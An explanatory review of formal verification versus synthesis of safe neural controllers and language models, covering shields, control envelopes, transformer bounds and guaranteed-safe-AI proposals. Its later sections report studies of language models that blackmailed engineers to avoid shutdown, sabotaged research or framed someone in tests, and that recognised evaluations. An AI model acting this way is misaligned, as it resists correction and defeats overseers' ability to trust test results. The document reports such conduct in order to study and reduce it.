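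Even comparisons on the same hardware can mislead. In Vorobyov and Ilyushin's early tests, their second method appeared to have a 27-fold advantage over a single GPU, but the single GPU had run with different settings and so had processed a different amount of work. They added an option that makes both versions process the same number of subproblems per round.

### An experiment that could settle the question

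A fair test would use the same system, specification, region and network design for synthesis and verification, and would increase only the system's size. A row of carts joined by springs would work, because each extra cart adds two state variables, its position and its speed. The specification could require every cart to stay within a fixed distance of its place, and the test could require every certificate to cover at least 80% of the safe states.

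At each size, the researchers would measure three costs with the same verifier and hardware:

- checking a controller that comes with a certificate
- finding a certificate for a given controller
- finding a controller and a certificate together

The controllers to be verified should come from ordinary reinforcement learning. Controllers from a synthesis program would make verification look too easy, because their training has already made them easier to verify. The researchers should also report results for safe and unsafe controllers separately, since finding a counterexample often takes much less time than finding a proof.

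Measurements of synthesis time must include failed runs. If each run takes an hour and one in four succeeds, getting a proof takes four hours on average, but a paper that describes only the successful run would report one. When a run reaches the time limit, the analysis should treat that limit as a minimum for the time needed.

Synthesis scales worse than verification if the ratio of synthesis time to verification time grows with the size of the system. Suppose finding a controller for two carts takes 20 times as long as checking one. If the ratio rises to 500 with six carts, synthesis scales worse, but if it stays at 20, synthesis is only slower.

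## When is it easier to build a safe controller than to check one?

A designer can choose a controller that is easy to prove safe, while a verifier has to handle whatever network somebody else trained. In the one-weight example, setting the gain to 1 gives a safe controller, and a line of algebra proves that it is safe. But a verifier might be given a network with a million neurons that behaves like a gain of 1, except perhaps in some tiny range of states. Proving that no such range exists could be far beyond any current verifier. As *Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification* (2025) points out, complete verification may be intractable even for a safe network.

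### Is verification easier than generation?

AI alignment researcher John Wentworth argues that verification is not generally easier than generation. His example is programs that halt. Writing one is trivial, such as a program that prints a word and stops, but no method can decide for every program whether it halts. In his view, the intuition that verification is easier comes from problems in NP, where solutions are quick to check by definition.

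Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, disagrees. He writes in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) that in research and development, "verification is much, much easier than generation in virtually every domain". The question matters to both of them because it affects whether people could hand alignment research to AI systems and check the results. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives examples that fit Christiano's view. A sudoku takes a long time to solve but almost none to check, and a site like Instagram takes a team years to build, but checking whether it works is quick.

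Seeing that a site works is much easier than showing that it has no hidden flaws. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), Wentworth says that most of the goods in his house are worse than they could be in ways he didn't notice when he bought them, because he didn't know what to look for. A reader commented below the essay that someone who generates can stay within the part of a field they understand well, while someone who verifies may have to deal with anything. This is the point that applies most directly to controllers.

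Defenders of Christiano's view reply that a buyer can refuse hard cases. For example, a buyer who can't tell whether a program halts can ask for one that obviously does. They add that a security hole may be hard to find but is usually easy to confirm once somebody points it out. That is true of counterexamples in general, but a safety specification requires proof that no holes remain, and confirming one hole after another doesn't provide it.

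Proof-carrying code, which George Necula and Peter Lee developed in the 1990s, requires whoever supplies a program to also supply a formal proof that it obeys a safety policy, for example that it never reads memory outside its own area. The receiving computer runs a small proof checker and rejects the program if the proof fails, so the computer's operator doesn't have to trust the supplier or work out why the program is safe.

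Multiplying two primes shows how much an attached proof can help. It is easy to multiply 10,007 by 10,009 to get 100,160,063. Someone given only the product could confirm that it has exactly two prime factors by dividing it by each prime in turn, and would find the first factor on the 1,230th attempt. With the factors attached, the check takes one multiplication and two quick tests that the factors are prime.

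Marabou's certificates do the same for neural networks. But verification is coNP-complete, so unless NP = coNP, some safe networks have no short safety proof of any kind. A designer can avoid those networks, but a verifier may be given one to check.

The complexity results therefore support different sides depending on what is being compared:

- **Building one safe network against judging any network.** This is Wentworth's comparison, and the results support him. Building can be trivial, while judging is coNP-complete for a single evaluation and undecidable for unlimited runs with exact numbers.
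- **Finding safe weights under someone else's conditions against checking given weights.** Here the Σ₂ᴾ theorem makes generation the harder task, under the usual conjectures.
- **Doing research against judging it.** This is Christiano's comparison. The theorems say nothing about it, because they need a formal specification and most research has none.

### Shields

A shield is a program that checks each of the network's actions before it reaches the system and replaces any that could lead to an unsafe state. The network itself does not need to be verified, because the proof only has to cover the shield and its fallback.

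The weak motor from the one-weight example has a maximum push of 0.15, so it can hold any state between −0.75 and 0.75. Its shield therefore allows a push u only if the next state, 1.2x + u, stays in that range. At x = 0.7, u must be −0.09 or lower, so if the network outputs 0, the shield changes it to −0.09. A shield that enforced only the real limit of 1 would allow the 0, and the state would move to 0.84, where the motor can no longer keep it from eventually passing 1.

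Control theorists call the range from −0.75 to 0.75 a control invariant set, because from every state in it, some available action keeps the system inside. *Control Invariant Sets for Neural Network Dynamical Systems and Recursive Feasibility* (2025) shows how to compute such sets in advance for systems modeled by ReLU networks, so that safety doesn't depend on one particular controller. When there are several variables, the shield also has to compute which correction to make. *Vancomycert* (2026), a case study of a certified drug-delivery system, describes filters that do this at every step by solving a quadratic program, a standard type of optimization problem that is fairly quick to solve.

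Xiong and Jagannathan (2021), in *Scalable Synthesis of Verified Controllers in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, use a shield during training as well as afterwards. Their method has three stages:

1. A program generates ten linear controllers with a standard design method, varying the costs and the dynamics slightly each time.
2. It looks for a schedule that switches between these controllers every 100 steps and provably keeps the system safe for 500 or 1,000 steps, despite a limited amount of noise. If 1,000 schedules fail, it generates new controllers.
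3. Reinforcement learning then trains a neural network behind the shield. Before each action, the shield predicts where the system could go next, and uses the linear controller's action instead if the system could leave the region that the proof covers.

During training on a model of a drone in wind, ordinary reinforcement learning broke the safety limits 864,467 times, while reinforcement learning with the shield never broke them. The shielded network also earned a higher reward than the ordinary network on 19 of 24 systems. On some of the others it did much worse, earning as little as 60% of the ordinary network's reward.

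The largest system with a verified shield consists of 32 copies of a helicopter model and has 896 state variables, over 100 times as many as CT-BaB's largest. Finding the shield took 49 minutes on average, and 64 copies exceeded the one-hour limit. But these systems have linear dynamics or are approximated as linear, with the error treated as noise, and the proofs mostly concern simple linear controllers. Xiong and Jagannathan trained networks only on systems with up to 224 variables and never verified the networks themselves, so the guarantee holds only while the shield is running.

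### Networks that are safe for any weights

A designer can also build a limit into the network so that no setting of the weights can break it. In the original one-weight example, the safe gains run from 0.2 to 2.2. Instead of training the gain θ directly, the designer can train a number w and set

θ = 0.2 + 2/(1 + e⁻ʷ)

The last term always lies between 0 and 2, so every w gives a safe gain. This meets the "for all x" requirement before training starts, leaving only ordinary training to perform the task.

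The same idea works for a whole network that drives the weak motor. At x = 0.7, the safe actions run from −0.15 to −0.09, so the last layer can output −0.15 + 0.06s, where the rest of the network computes s, a number between 0 and 1. At other states, only the endpoints of the range in the formula change. The PLNet has part of a stability proof built in the same way.

However, the designer must know the safe range of actions at every state. Finding it takes a little algebra for the weak motor, but for a system with many variables it requires computing a control invariant set, which can itself be hard. If the designer can find only a small set, the network is limited to actions that keep the system inside it, even if better actions would also be safe.

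### Proving an envelope once

In *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024) developed VerSAILLE, which checks the network before deployment so that the network needs no shield. The method starts from a control envelope, a set of rules that lists the permitted actions in each state. An expert uses the proof assistant KeYmaera X to prove that every controller that obeys the rules is safe for unlimited time. The proof uses differential dynamic logic, which can describe both a program's decisions and a physical system's continuous changes. VerSAILLE then turns the envelope into a specification for the network alone.

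*Of Good Demons and Bad Angels* (Teuber, Lohar and Beckert, 2025) illustrates this with a robot near a wall. Once per second, the robot measures its distance p from the wall and chooses a speed v toward it. The envelope permits any v from 0 to p. After one second the distance is p − v, which can't be negative, so a robot that stays within the envelope never hits the wall, however long it runs. To verify a network f, a program only has to prove that f(p) lies between 0 and p for every p ≥ 0, without following the loop from step to step.

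VerSAILLE gets around the undecidability of verifying unlimited runs because it may fail to prove that a safe network is safe. A network that breaks the envelope's rules somewhere might still never cause a crash, but VerSAILLE cannot prove that it won't.

Realistic envelopes are more complicated. Braking distance, for instance, grows with the square of the speed, but most network verifiers accept only linear conditions. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer therefore wrote a second program, Mosaic, which divides the specification into linear pieces, passes them to an existing verifier and checks any apparent counterexample against the exact condition. For aircraft collision avoidance, Mosaic produced about 19,000 queries, while a simpler way of dividing the specification could have produced up to 39 trillion.

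They tried the method on three systems:

- **Collision avoidance.** There are eight networks, one for each previous instruction to the pilot, with 270 ReLUs each. When the other aircraft flies level, only two of the eight are safe, and each proof took about 20 minutes. For the other six, the program found a first counterexample within an hour and a half and mapped every unsafe region within five and a half hours. In one case, a network that had told the pilot to climb reversed its advice, which led to a near collision six seconds later.
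- **Cruise control.** The program either proved a network safe or found all its counterexamples in 47 to 300 seconds.
- **Steering an airship in wind.** A controller that performed very well in tests turned out to be unsafe in large parts of its input space, because certain unlikely gusts could defeat it.

The positive results are narrow. Even the two safe networks have counterexamples when the other aircraft climbs or descends. The largest networks the method had verified had 270 ReLUs, although these proofs cover the full range of inputs.

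One envelope can serve many networks. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025) gives an envelope for highway driving that can be used either as a shield or as a specification for a network. Its proof keeps quantities such as braking power symbolic, so it doesn't have to be redone for each car.

### An envelope that survives rounding

The robot's envelope is safe only with exact arithmetic. When the robot touches the wall, the only permitted speed is 0, and rounding that up even slightly causes a collision. Stopping earlier doesn't help, because further errors could still push the robot closer until it touches the wall. No network can fix this, because the envelope has no margin for rounding error.

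Teuber, Lohar and Beckert treat the problem as a game in which one player picks the actions and the other picks the errors, up to a fixed size. An envelope is robust if the first player can always stay safe. The robot's envelope becomes robust if the robot may also back away and must choose a speed at least δ below p, where δ is the largest possible error. The controller v = 9.5 − 100/(p + 10) leaves a large enough margin for these errors. Suppose the robot is touching the wall, but its sensor reads 0.25. The controller outputs about −0.256, so even if an error adds 0.25 to the speed, the robot still moves away.

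The cruise-control envelope from 2024 had a similar flaw. It relied on the car braking at exactly its maximum rate, which can't be guaranteed with real brakes and rounded numbers. Teuber, Lohar and Beckert had to revise the envelope and prove it safe again. Allowing for errors increased the time to verify the cruise-control network from 2 to 9 minutes. The two safe collision-avoidance networks also passed, but took 27 and 19 minutes instead of 19 and 16. Another program then generated code whose rounding error provably stays within the limit, so the guarantee also covers the arithmetic on the chip.

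### Checking each input as it arrives

Marro and Lombardi avoid the search for robust weights in a different way. Their defense, Counter-Attack, leaves the classifier unchanged and tests its robustness at each input when that input arrives. It runs an exact attack, which finds the nearest input with a different label. If that input is within a distance ε, Counter-Attack withholds the label and can pass the case to a slower model or a person. Otherwise it returns the classifier's label.

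Suppose a car's classifier says "brake" when the measured gap is below 10 meters, and ε is 0.5. An attacker changes a reading of 9.8 to 10.2 so that the car doesn't brake. Counter-Attack finds readings below 10 within 0.5 of 10.2, so it refuses. The same argument works for any classifier. If an attacker moves an input by at most ε and changes its label, then the original input lies within ε of the new one and has a different label, so the test must catch it. (The theorem as printed says "greater than or equal to ε", but the argument needs "at most ε".)

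Running the exact attack is NP-hard. An attacker who can move inputs farther than ε may still succeed, but has to find an input that gets the same wrong label as every input within ε of it. Marro and Lombardi prove that this "there is, for all" question is Σ₂ᴾ-complete. The attacker now faces the harder kind of question that the defender faces in training. The gap can't be wider in terms of these classes, because attacking a classifier is never more than one level above running it.

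As with the other hardness results, this concerns the worst case. An attacker who can shift the car's reading by 0.8 can change 9.8 to 10.6, and Counter-Attack does not detect the change. The defense also refuses unaltered readings between 9.5 and 10.5. It refuses more inputs when the classifier is less robust, so Marro and Lombardi recommend using it in addition to robust training.

Exact attacks are slow even on small networks. Experiments with 18 networks of 2,000 to 80,000 parameters and about 4,600 images took roughly 45,000 core-hours. A set of quick attacks needed about 8 hours on one desktop computer and overestimated the distance to the nearest differently labeled image by only 2% to 5% on average. But using quick attacks gives up the guarantee. Bound propagation would keep it but refuse some robust inputs.

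### Where the hard search goes

Shields, built-in limits and envelopes all rely on a model of the system. If the weak motor's real maximum push is 0.14 instead of 0.15, a state of 0.75 moves to 0.76 even at full power and eventually leaves the safe interval, although the proof is correct for the model. Counter-Attack doesn't need a model of the system, but without one it can't show that a closed loop is safe. It also needs a safe response for when it rejects an input. A car at highway speed can't wait for a person to decide, so it would also need a fallback controller.

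The hard search disappears in some cases, such as stabilizing linear systems with full measurements and no limits on the gains. With Xiong and Jagannathan's shields, the search is smaller but doesn't disappear, because the program looks for a schedule of linear controllers instead of thousands of network weights. Many attempts still fail. For 16 helicopters, one attempt took 164 seconds on average, but finding a shield that passed took 458 seconds.

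With VerSAILLE, people do much of the searching. The collision-avoidance proofs depend on an envelope that other researchers had already designed and proved safe, and people had to repair the cruise-control envelope. This work can be worthwhile if many networks share an envelope. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer mention a tool, CESAR, that can synthesize envelopes automatically, but then a computer has to search again, for rules instead of weights. VerSAILLE also doesn't produce a safe network, so when six of eight networks fail, someone still has to train better ones.

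People also have to write the specification. Wentworth argues in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* that stating formally what a program should do often takes at least as much work as writing the program. The specification for the robot near the wall is p ≥ 0, but there is no comparable formula for driving considerately, so a designer can't build considerate driving into a network or prove that an envelope guarantees it.

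## How far do proofs reach for transformers and language models?

Transformers are the networks behind today's language models. Published proofs about them cover small models, single parts of larger ones, or short answers to one prompt at a time. Researchers have not been able to go further because the bounds become too loose or take too long to compute, and because nobody has written down a formula to prove for most of the behavior people want from a language model.

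### Attention multiplies two unknowns

A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represents each token as a list of numbers. Its attention heads combine information from different tokens. For each token, a head computes a query from that token, and a key and a value from every token available to it. It multiplies the query by each key, entry by entry, and adds up the results to get a score s. The head then averages the values using softmax, which makes each value's weight proportional to eˢ.

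In a ReLU network with fixed weights, every multiplication is by a known number. In attention, the query and the key both depend on the input, so their product has two unknowns even when the weights are fixed. Such products are part of what makes synthesis hard, and in transformers they make verification harder too. They may be one reason the vision transformers in the competition that Ladner and colleagues report on were so hard to verify.

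Suppose the query q and the key k are single numbers between −1 and 1. A verifier can bound their product from above with either of two planes:

- q − k + 1
- k − q + 1

At q = 1 and k = −1, the product is −1. The second plane is exact there, but the first gives 3. At q = −1 and k = 1, the first plane is exact and the second gives 3. Taking the lower of the two planes at every point would give a tighter bound, but that bound is no longer a plane, and the number of cases would grow exponentially as the bounds pass through the network.

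*Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (Liu, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) instead averages the two planes, with weight 1 − α on the first and α on the second. Every α from 0 to 1 gives a correct bound, so a program can adjust α in small steps, as α-CROWN does with its slopes. An earlier method always used the first plane.

The tests compared both methods on classifiers with one to six layers that decide whether a review is positive or negative. For each sentence, they measured how far the numbers representing one word could change before the proof failed. The two methods did about equally well with one layer, but with six layers the new one certified changes up to 3.6 times as large. Each proof still covers only small changes to the numbers representing one word in one sentence.

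### Certifying one head of GPT-2

In *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention*, Ataei (2026) proved that finding the largest output of a single attention head is NP-hard, even with only two tokens, if every number in their lists can vary within its own range. Once the score can vary by a moderate amount, no polynomial-time method can estimate this maximum to within 0.5% of the output's range in every such case, unless P = NP.

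The softmax is not to blame, because the problem becomes easy when the query is fixed. Measured in one direction, the head's output is the sum of eˢ·v over all tokens, divided by the sum of eˢ, where v is a token's value. The output exceeds a number λ exactly when

the sum of eˢ·(v − λ) is greater than 0

With a fixed query, each term depends on only one token. A program can therefore maximize each term separately, add up the results, and try different values of λ until it finds the largest output. If the query also varies, it changes all the scores, so the program can't maximize the terms separately.

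The same method works for lists of replacement words. A sentence of 20 tokens with ten options for each has 10²⁰ versions. By solving a separate problem for each query option, the program can find the exact worst case for one head from about 1,900 scores.

For the general case, Ataei developed a bound that analyzes all the products in a head together. CROWN bounds each operation separately. The test used all 144 heads of GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, and five prompts of about 20 tokens. Every token could change by a small percentage of its size. The table gives the typical overestimate as a share of the output's actual range:

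| Allowed change | CROWN | Ataei's bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 8.3% | 0.9% |
| 0.5% | 64% | 4.8% |
| 1% | 217% | 9.8% |

For input changes of 1%, CROWN's bound typically overshoots by more than twice the output's full range, which makes it nearly useless. The tighter bound takes about 22 seconds per head to compute, while CROWN takes at most 0.02 seconds. These times exclude the rest of the model because each proof covers one head and starts from changes to that head's own inputs.

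Proofs about parts of a model can still help researchers who study how it works. These researchers usually examine one input at a time. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) extends such findings to a range of similar inputs. Its method can certify, for example, that the same few tokens receive the most attention across that range.

### Errors grow with depth

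Vorobyov and Ilyushin give an example of how interval bounds loosen from layer to layer. Let x₁ and x₂ lie between −1 and 1. The first layer computes their sum and their difference, and the second adds them, which gives 2x₁. The true range is −2 to 2. Interval arithmetic bounds the sum and the difference each between −2 and 2, but it doesn't account for both depending on the same inputs, so it bounds the total between −4 and 4. If a network repeated this pattern ten times, in 20 layers, the final computed range would be 1,024 times too wide.

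CROWN avoids this error, but it loses accuracy at every nonlinear operation. Ataei measured this loss on several of GPT-2's 12 blocks, each of which contains attention heads and an ordinary network. CROWN's bound was typically more than 100 times too large for the part of a block's response that is not proportional to the change in its input. A proof about the whole model would have to pass through all 12 blocks.

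### Counting the possible prompts

A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 50,000¹⁰, or about 10⁴⁷, prompts of ten tokens and about 10⁴⁷⁰ prompts of 100 tokens.

A large number of inputs does not by itself prevent a proof. A car has infinitely many starting states, but a verifier can describe them with a few boxes and bound the controller's output on each box. Prompts are harder to group this way. Adding the word "not" can reverse the meaning of a request, and most points between the numbers that represent two words don't correspond to any word. A box large enough to contain many different prompts also contains many points that aren't text, and the bounds have to cover those too.

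One alternative is to test a sample of prompts. *Lumos* (2025) describes certificates for the probability that a model responds acceptably to prompts from a chosen distribution. For instance, if a model passes on all 300 independently drawn prompts, one can be 95% confident that it fails on fewer than 1% of the distribution. Statistical certificates are much weaker than the "for all" guarantees in the rest of this comparison, because someone who wants the model to misbehave will look for the prompts on which it fails, however rare they are.

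### Bounding the answers to one prompt

Generating text is also a closed loop. The model gives a probability for every possible next token, a program picks one at random according to these probabilities, and the chosen token becomes part of the next input. Even for a single prompt, the number of possible answers grows exponentially with their length.

*BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) computes guaranteed limits on the probability that a language model's answer passes a fixed test. It explores the tree of possible answers, always extending the most probable unfinished one. Suppose answers with a total probability of 70% have passed, answers with a total probability of 12% have failed, and the remaining 18% is unexplored. The probability of passing must then lie between 70% and 88%. Exploring further narrows this range, and the range is correct whenever the program stops.

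They tested five models with 4 to 70 billion parameters, far more than in any of the other proofs here. Most of the prompts contained instructions designed to provoke bad answers. The program called a prompt "safe" if it could prove that at least 90% of the probability went to acceptable answers, and "risky" if it could prove the opposite. On 300 prompts that tested for toxic language, the results for two of the models were:

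| Model | Proved safe | Proved risky | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 142 | 54 | 104 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 1 | 279 | 20 |

Each prompt took about two minutes. The method can handle such large models because it only runs them, without bounding what happens inside. But "safe" allows one toxic answer in ten, and each result covers only one prompt.

The answers were also limited to 32 tokens, or 16 in a test for leaked email addresses. Longer answers are harder because the probability spreads over more branches. If the most likely next token always had a probability of 99%, the most likely answer would have a probability of 72% at 32 tokens, but only 0.004% at 1,000.

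Wadhwa and colleagues also used the method on models that write out their reasoning before they answer. In a code security test, they looked at cases where the code drafted in the reasoning passed the check. For 22% of these cases in one model and 49% in another, they proved that the final answer still had more than a 10% chance of failing.

*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) searches for harmful answers more directly, using the model's internal activity to choose which branches to explore. The search gives a guaranteed lower bound on the probability of a harmful answer, even when that probability is very small. Wadhwa and colleagues point out that such a bound can show that a model is unsafe but never that it is safe.

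### Using an explanation to shorten a proof

Most verifiers don't use knowledge of how a particular network does its task. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested whether such knowledge can make proofs shorter. They trained 151 small transformers, each with one layer and one attention head, to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. There are about 17 million possible lists, so a program can run each model on all of them and calculate its exact accuracy, which averaged 99.92% across the 151 models.

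The networks all work in much the same way. The head gives each number about 3.4 times the weight of the next lower integer, then copies what it reads. If a list contains 30 and 50, the 50 gets about 50 billion times as much weight as the 30, so the head copies the 50.

The network's structure allows a shorter proof. Because the head computes an average, the network must be right on the list 10, 30, 50, 20 if it is right on certain simpler lists, such as 10, 10, 50, 20 and 30, 30, 50, 20. The simpler lists keep the largest and last numbers and fill the other places with copies of a single number. The program needs to check only these lists. An even shorter proof treats all numbers far below the largest as one group and assumes the worst case for them.

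| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every list | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check only the simpler lists | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also group the small numbers | 2 million | 70.2% |

These proofs cover every possible input, unlike the robustness proofs for text classifiers. The second proof takes about four million times fewer operations than the first and loses less than five percentage points. In the third, the explanation leaves out details of the real network, so the proof has to assume that each missing detail does as much damage as possible.

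This problem gets worse when several simplifications follow one another. Gross and colleagues tried replacing each of the matrices behind the attention scores with a simpler one. The errors were small, but they didn't know how the errors combined, so they had to assume the worst combination. The resulting bound was orders of magnitude too large and guaranteed almost nothing.

People also had to write these proofs by hand for each task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines a way to generate them from a crosscoder, an extra network that describes the activity in all of a model's layers with a single set of features. At each layer, the bound on the total error is

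K·(error from the previous layer) + new error

where K is the most that the layer can magnify a difference. If K is 3 and every layer adds an error of 0.01, the bound after 12 layers is already above 2,600. On a language model with 33 million parameters that writes simple stories, the method gave useful bounds within single layers but none for the whole model.

Training can help here, as it does for controllers. Adding a penalty during training made the crosscoder rely mostly on one feature for each neuron. Keeping only that feature preserved 63% of the full description's performance, compared with 10% without the penalty. Ataei similarly suggests training attention heads to be easier to certify. Neither approach has yet led to a proof about a complete language model.

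### The missing specification

Even with unlimited computing power, we could not prove "this model does not deceive people," because no one has yet written it as a formula. A definition of deception would have to cover what the model represents as true, what the listener comes to believe, and whether the model produced the statement in order to cause a false belief. Nobody knows how to express these as conditions on a network's weights and outputs.

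Wadhwa and colleagues acknowledge that harmfulness has no complete formal specification, so they use tests that a computer can run. An answer counts as toxic if a particular classifier scores it, or any prefix of it, at 0.5 or higher. An answer leaks private data if it contains one of 3,294 email addresses. The proofs are correct for these definitions, but a cruel remark that the classifier misses still counts as acceptable.

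When a toxicity classifier stands in for a formal specification, its flaws do more damage in synthesis than in verification. A verifier may give the wrong verdict on some networks, but a synthesis program searches for weights that satisfy the classifier and may find a model whose toxic answers happen to get low scores. The same problem arises when an image classifier achieves perfect robustness by giving every image the same label.

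For most properties people want from large models, then, neither verification nor synthesis is a well-defined problem yet, and the complexity results don't apply.

Some useful properties are easier to state. "The program never sends data to an address outside this list" can be written as a formula about actions, and a shield can enforce it without analyzing the model that chooses the actions. But a model that satisfies this rule can still mislead its user.

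### The programme for guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues argue in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) that powerful AI systems should come with formal guarantees. Their framework has three components:

- a **world model**, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect the world
- a **safety specification**, which states which effects are acceptable
- a **verifier**, which provides a proof that the system meets the specification, as long as the world model is accurate

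The car controller fits this framework, with the equation for the car's motion as its world model and the maximum distance from the line as its specification. The main argument for extending the approach to advanced AI is that tests can miss rare failures, while a proof covers every case the world model includes. If a language model writes a program or designs a controller, the verifier can check the program or controller instead of the model's weights, which avoids the loose bounds for transformers.

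The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds a programme based on this idea, called Safeguarded AI, which Dalrymple originally led. One part, Technical Area 2, was meant to develop AI systems that could do the necessary modeling and proving. In an interview published in November 2025 (ARIA, 2025), Dalrymple said the agency had stopped selecting a team for the next phase because it would probably have chosen none of the applicants, and because many of the capabilities it wanted to fund now seemed likely to arrive soon anyway.

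The programme has since put more effort into mathematical tools. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, building a mathematical assurance toolkit remains the core mission, and the first applications will probably be in cybersecurity and microelectronics.

Critics doubt that anyone can build accurate enough world models. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argues that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of formal rules. Even with such rules, a proof about the real world would need more precise data on initial conditions than anyone could collect. Dickson adds that engineers have known about these limits for decades.

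Zac Hatfield-Dodds makes a similar point in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk about proposals for provably safe AI, and thinks one proposal would require "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". Hatfield-Dodds supports using AI to write verified software, but does not consider it a substitute for making AI systems themselves safe.

Supporters of the programme accept many of the specific difficulties but argue that AI is now reducing the expert work that proofs require, which is one reason formal methods have spread slowly. They also expect AI to give attackers new abilities, which would make software with proven security more valuable.

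The objection about world models is strongest for claims about people, living things or the open environment. It matters less for software and chip logic, whose rules people designed and can write down exactly. The programme's new focus therefore avoids much of the criticism, but moves away from the hardest questions about advanced AI. A proof that a server's software never reads the wrong part of its memory does not show whether the language model running on that server is honest.

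### What changes when AI writes the proofs

AI systems are already reducing the work needed to produce proofs. ChatGPT 5.6 proved a hardness result for output feedback, and two researchers used Claude Code to build the verifier Vibecheck. If AI can also write proofs about particular networks, it could replace the manual work that limited Gross and colleagues' approach. As with proof-carrying code, people would not have to trust the AI that supplied the proof.

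Making proofs easier to produce does not make loose bounds tight, however. If the errors in an explanation do cancel out from layer to layer, an AI system may find the reason and prove that they cancel. But Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short reason to find.

A proof checker also can't check whether a formula expresses what people meant. Because of the mistake in Wu, Clark and colleagues' code, a better prover would only have proved the wrong condition faster. Yang and colleagues could spot the mistake because they could compare the code with a precise mathematical statement of the intended condition. No such statement exists for honesty.

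## Should assurance of large models rest on training or on checks afterwards?

Even if checking a network is easier than finding a safe one, the complexity theorems don't support letting developers train large language models however they like and put their safety effort into checking the result. That policy would rely on post-hoc assurance, which comes from examining the finished model, instead of training-time assurance, which comes from the training process itself.

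The theorems compare an exact proof with an exact search. Nobody has written a specification for most of the behavior people want from a language model, so developers can do neither. They adjust the weights with examples and rewards, then try the model on a limited number of prompts. No theorem establishes which of these takes less effort or is more reliable. Even for small networks with a clear specification, verification is easy only in comparison with synthesis, since it is coNP-complete.

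Testing a language model is also falsification, not verification. A team that finds no bad behavior has not proved there is none, because its tests may have missed some, just as 100 random starts can miss the flaw in a controller with a gain of 0.19.

A check that rejects a model doesn't supply a better one either. In 2025, Anthropic found that language models from several companies, including its own, sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional scenarios to avoid being shut down. The tests didn't show why, so Anthropic's researchers had to work out whether training had accidentally encouraged blackmail, whether the behavior had spread from training on other tasks, or whether safety training had left a gap. They now think the gap was mostly responsible. *Returning to ARC* (2026) likewise treats detecting misalignment (behavior or goals that conflict with what the developer intended) as separate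 from preventing it. Detection helps if it leads someone to fix the model or regulate it.

Developers' safety arguments draw on both kinds of assurance. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the company's models are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that it doesn't know about. The report gives four grounds: experience with earlier models, experience with adversarially designed training processes, the training of the current models, and tests of those models. Alone, each supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Together they can support a stronger conclusion, but only if they don't all fail for the same reason. For example, if models behave differently when they recognize a test, that undermines the tests of current models and probably much of the experience with earlier ones.

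### Does training carry over to new situations?

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, compared several ways to train Claude Sonnet 4, an older Anthropic model, not to misbehave. Each of three tests gave the model a goal and an unethical way to reach it: blackmail, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. The table shows how often it misbehaved, averaged over the tests.

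| Additional training data | Size | Misbehavior |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Refusals in scenarios like the tests | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Refusals that also explain the ethical reasons | 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| More of the same | 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face an ethical dilemma | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

Examples with good reasons helped much more than thousands of examples of the right action, which helped only a little. The advice data is the most surprising case, because the user faces the dilemma and the model only discusses it. Most of the improvement from this data came from having a Claude model rewrite each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, the company's statement of how Claude should behave. Without this step, misbehavior rose to 19%.

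Two training sets reached about 1%, but their low scores are not equally good evidence of safety. Training on scenarios like the tests lowered the test scores but did not reduce misalignment in separate automated audits. The model trained on advice did best in a broader assessment. Anthropic had trained the released models Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 on scenarios like the tests. Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone in those scenarios, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without removing much of it.

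They also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AI systems that behave well. The stories were not about blackmail, yet the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. In a related experiment, the benefits of training on the constitution lasted through later reinforcement learning.

Other researchers have had less success. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes a similar experiment with documents about well-behaved and badly behaved AI. The effects tended to disappear after the model learned to reason at length, and they did not carry over to more realistic tests. Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies the inner workings of models, writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" (Lindsey 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). Attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behavior only in narrow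 contexts.

These findings are compatible, because the experiments used different models and documents. But they make it hard to predict whether a new training method will carry over. Kutasov and colleagues don't fully understand why models learn the constitution better from documents than from conversations, and they ran most of their experiments on Anthropic's smaller models.

The order of training matters too. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) gave two models the same final training after training each on different documents about how it should behave. The models could end up with different values. A record of the final training stage is therefore weak evidence of how a model will behave in situations that stage didn't cover.

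In all these studies, researchers tested the model after training to see whether the training had worked. Training-time assurance for language models is therefore no more reliable than the tests used to check it.

### What a pass means when the model recognizes the test

Language models increasingly recognize when they are being tested. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that in 96% of runs of one pre-release test, a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated.

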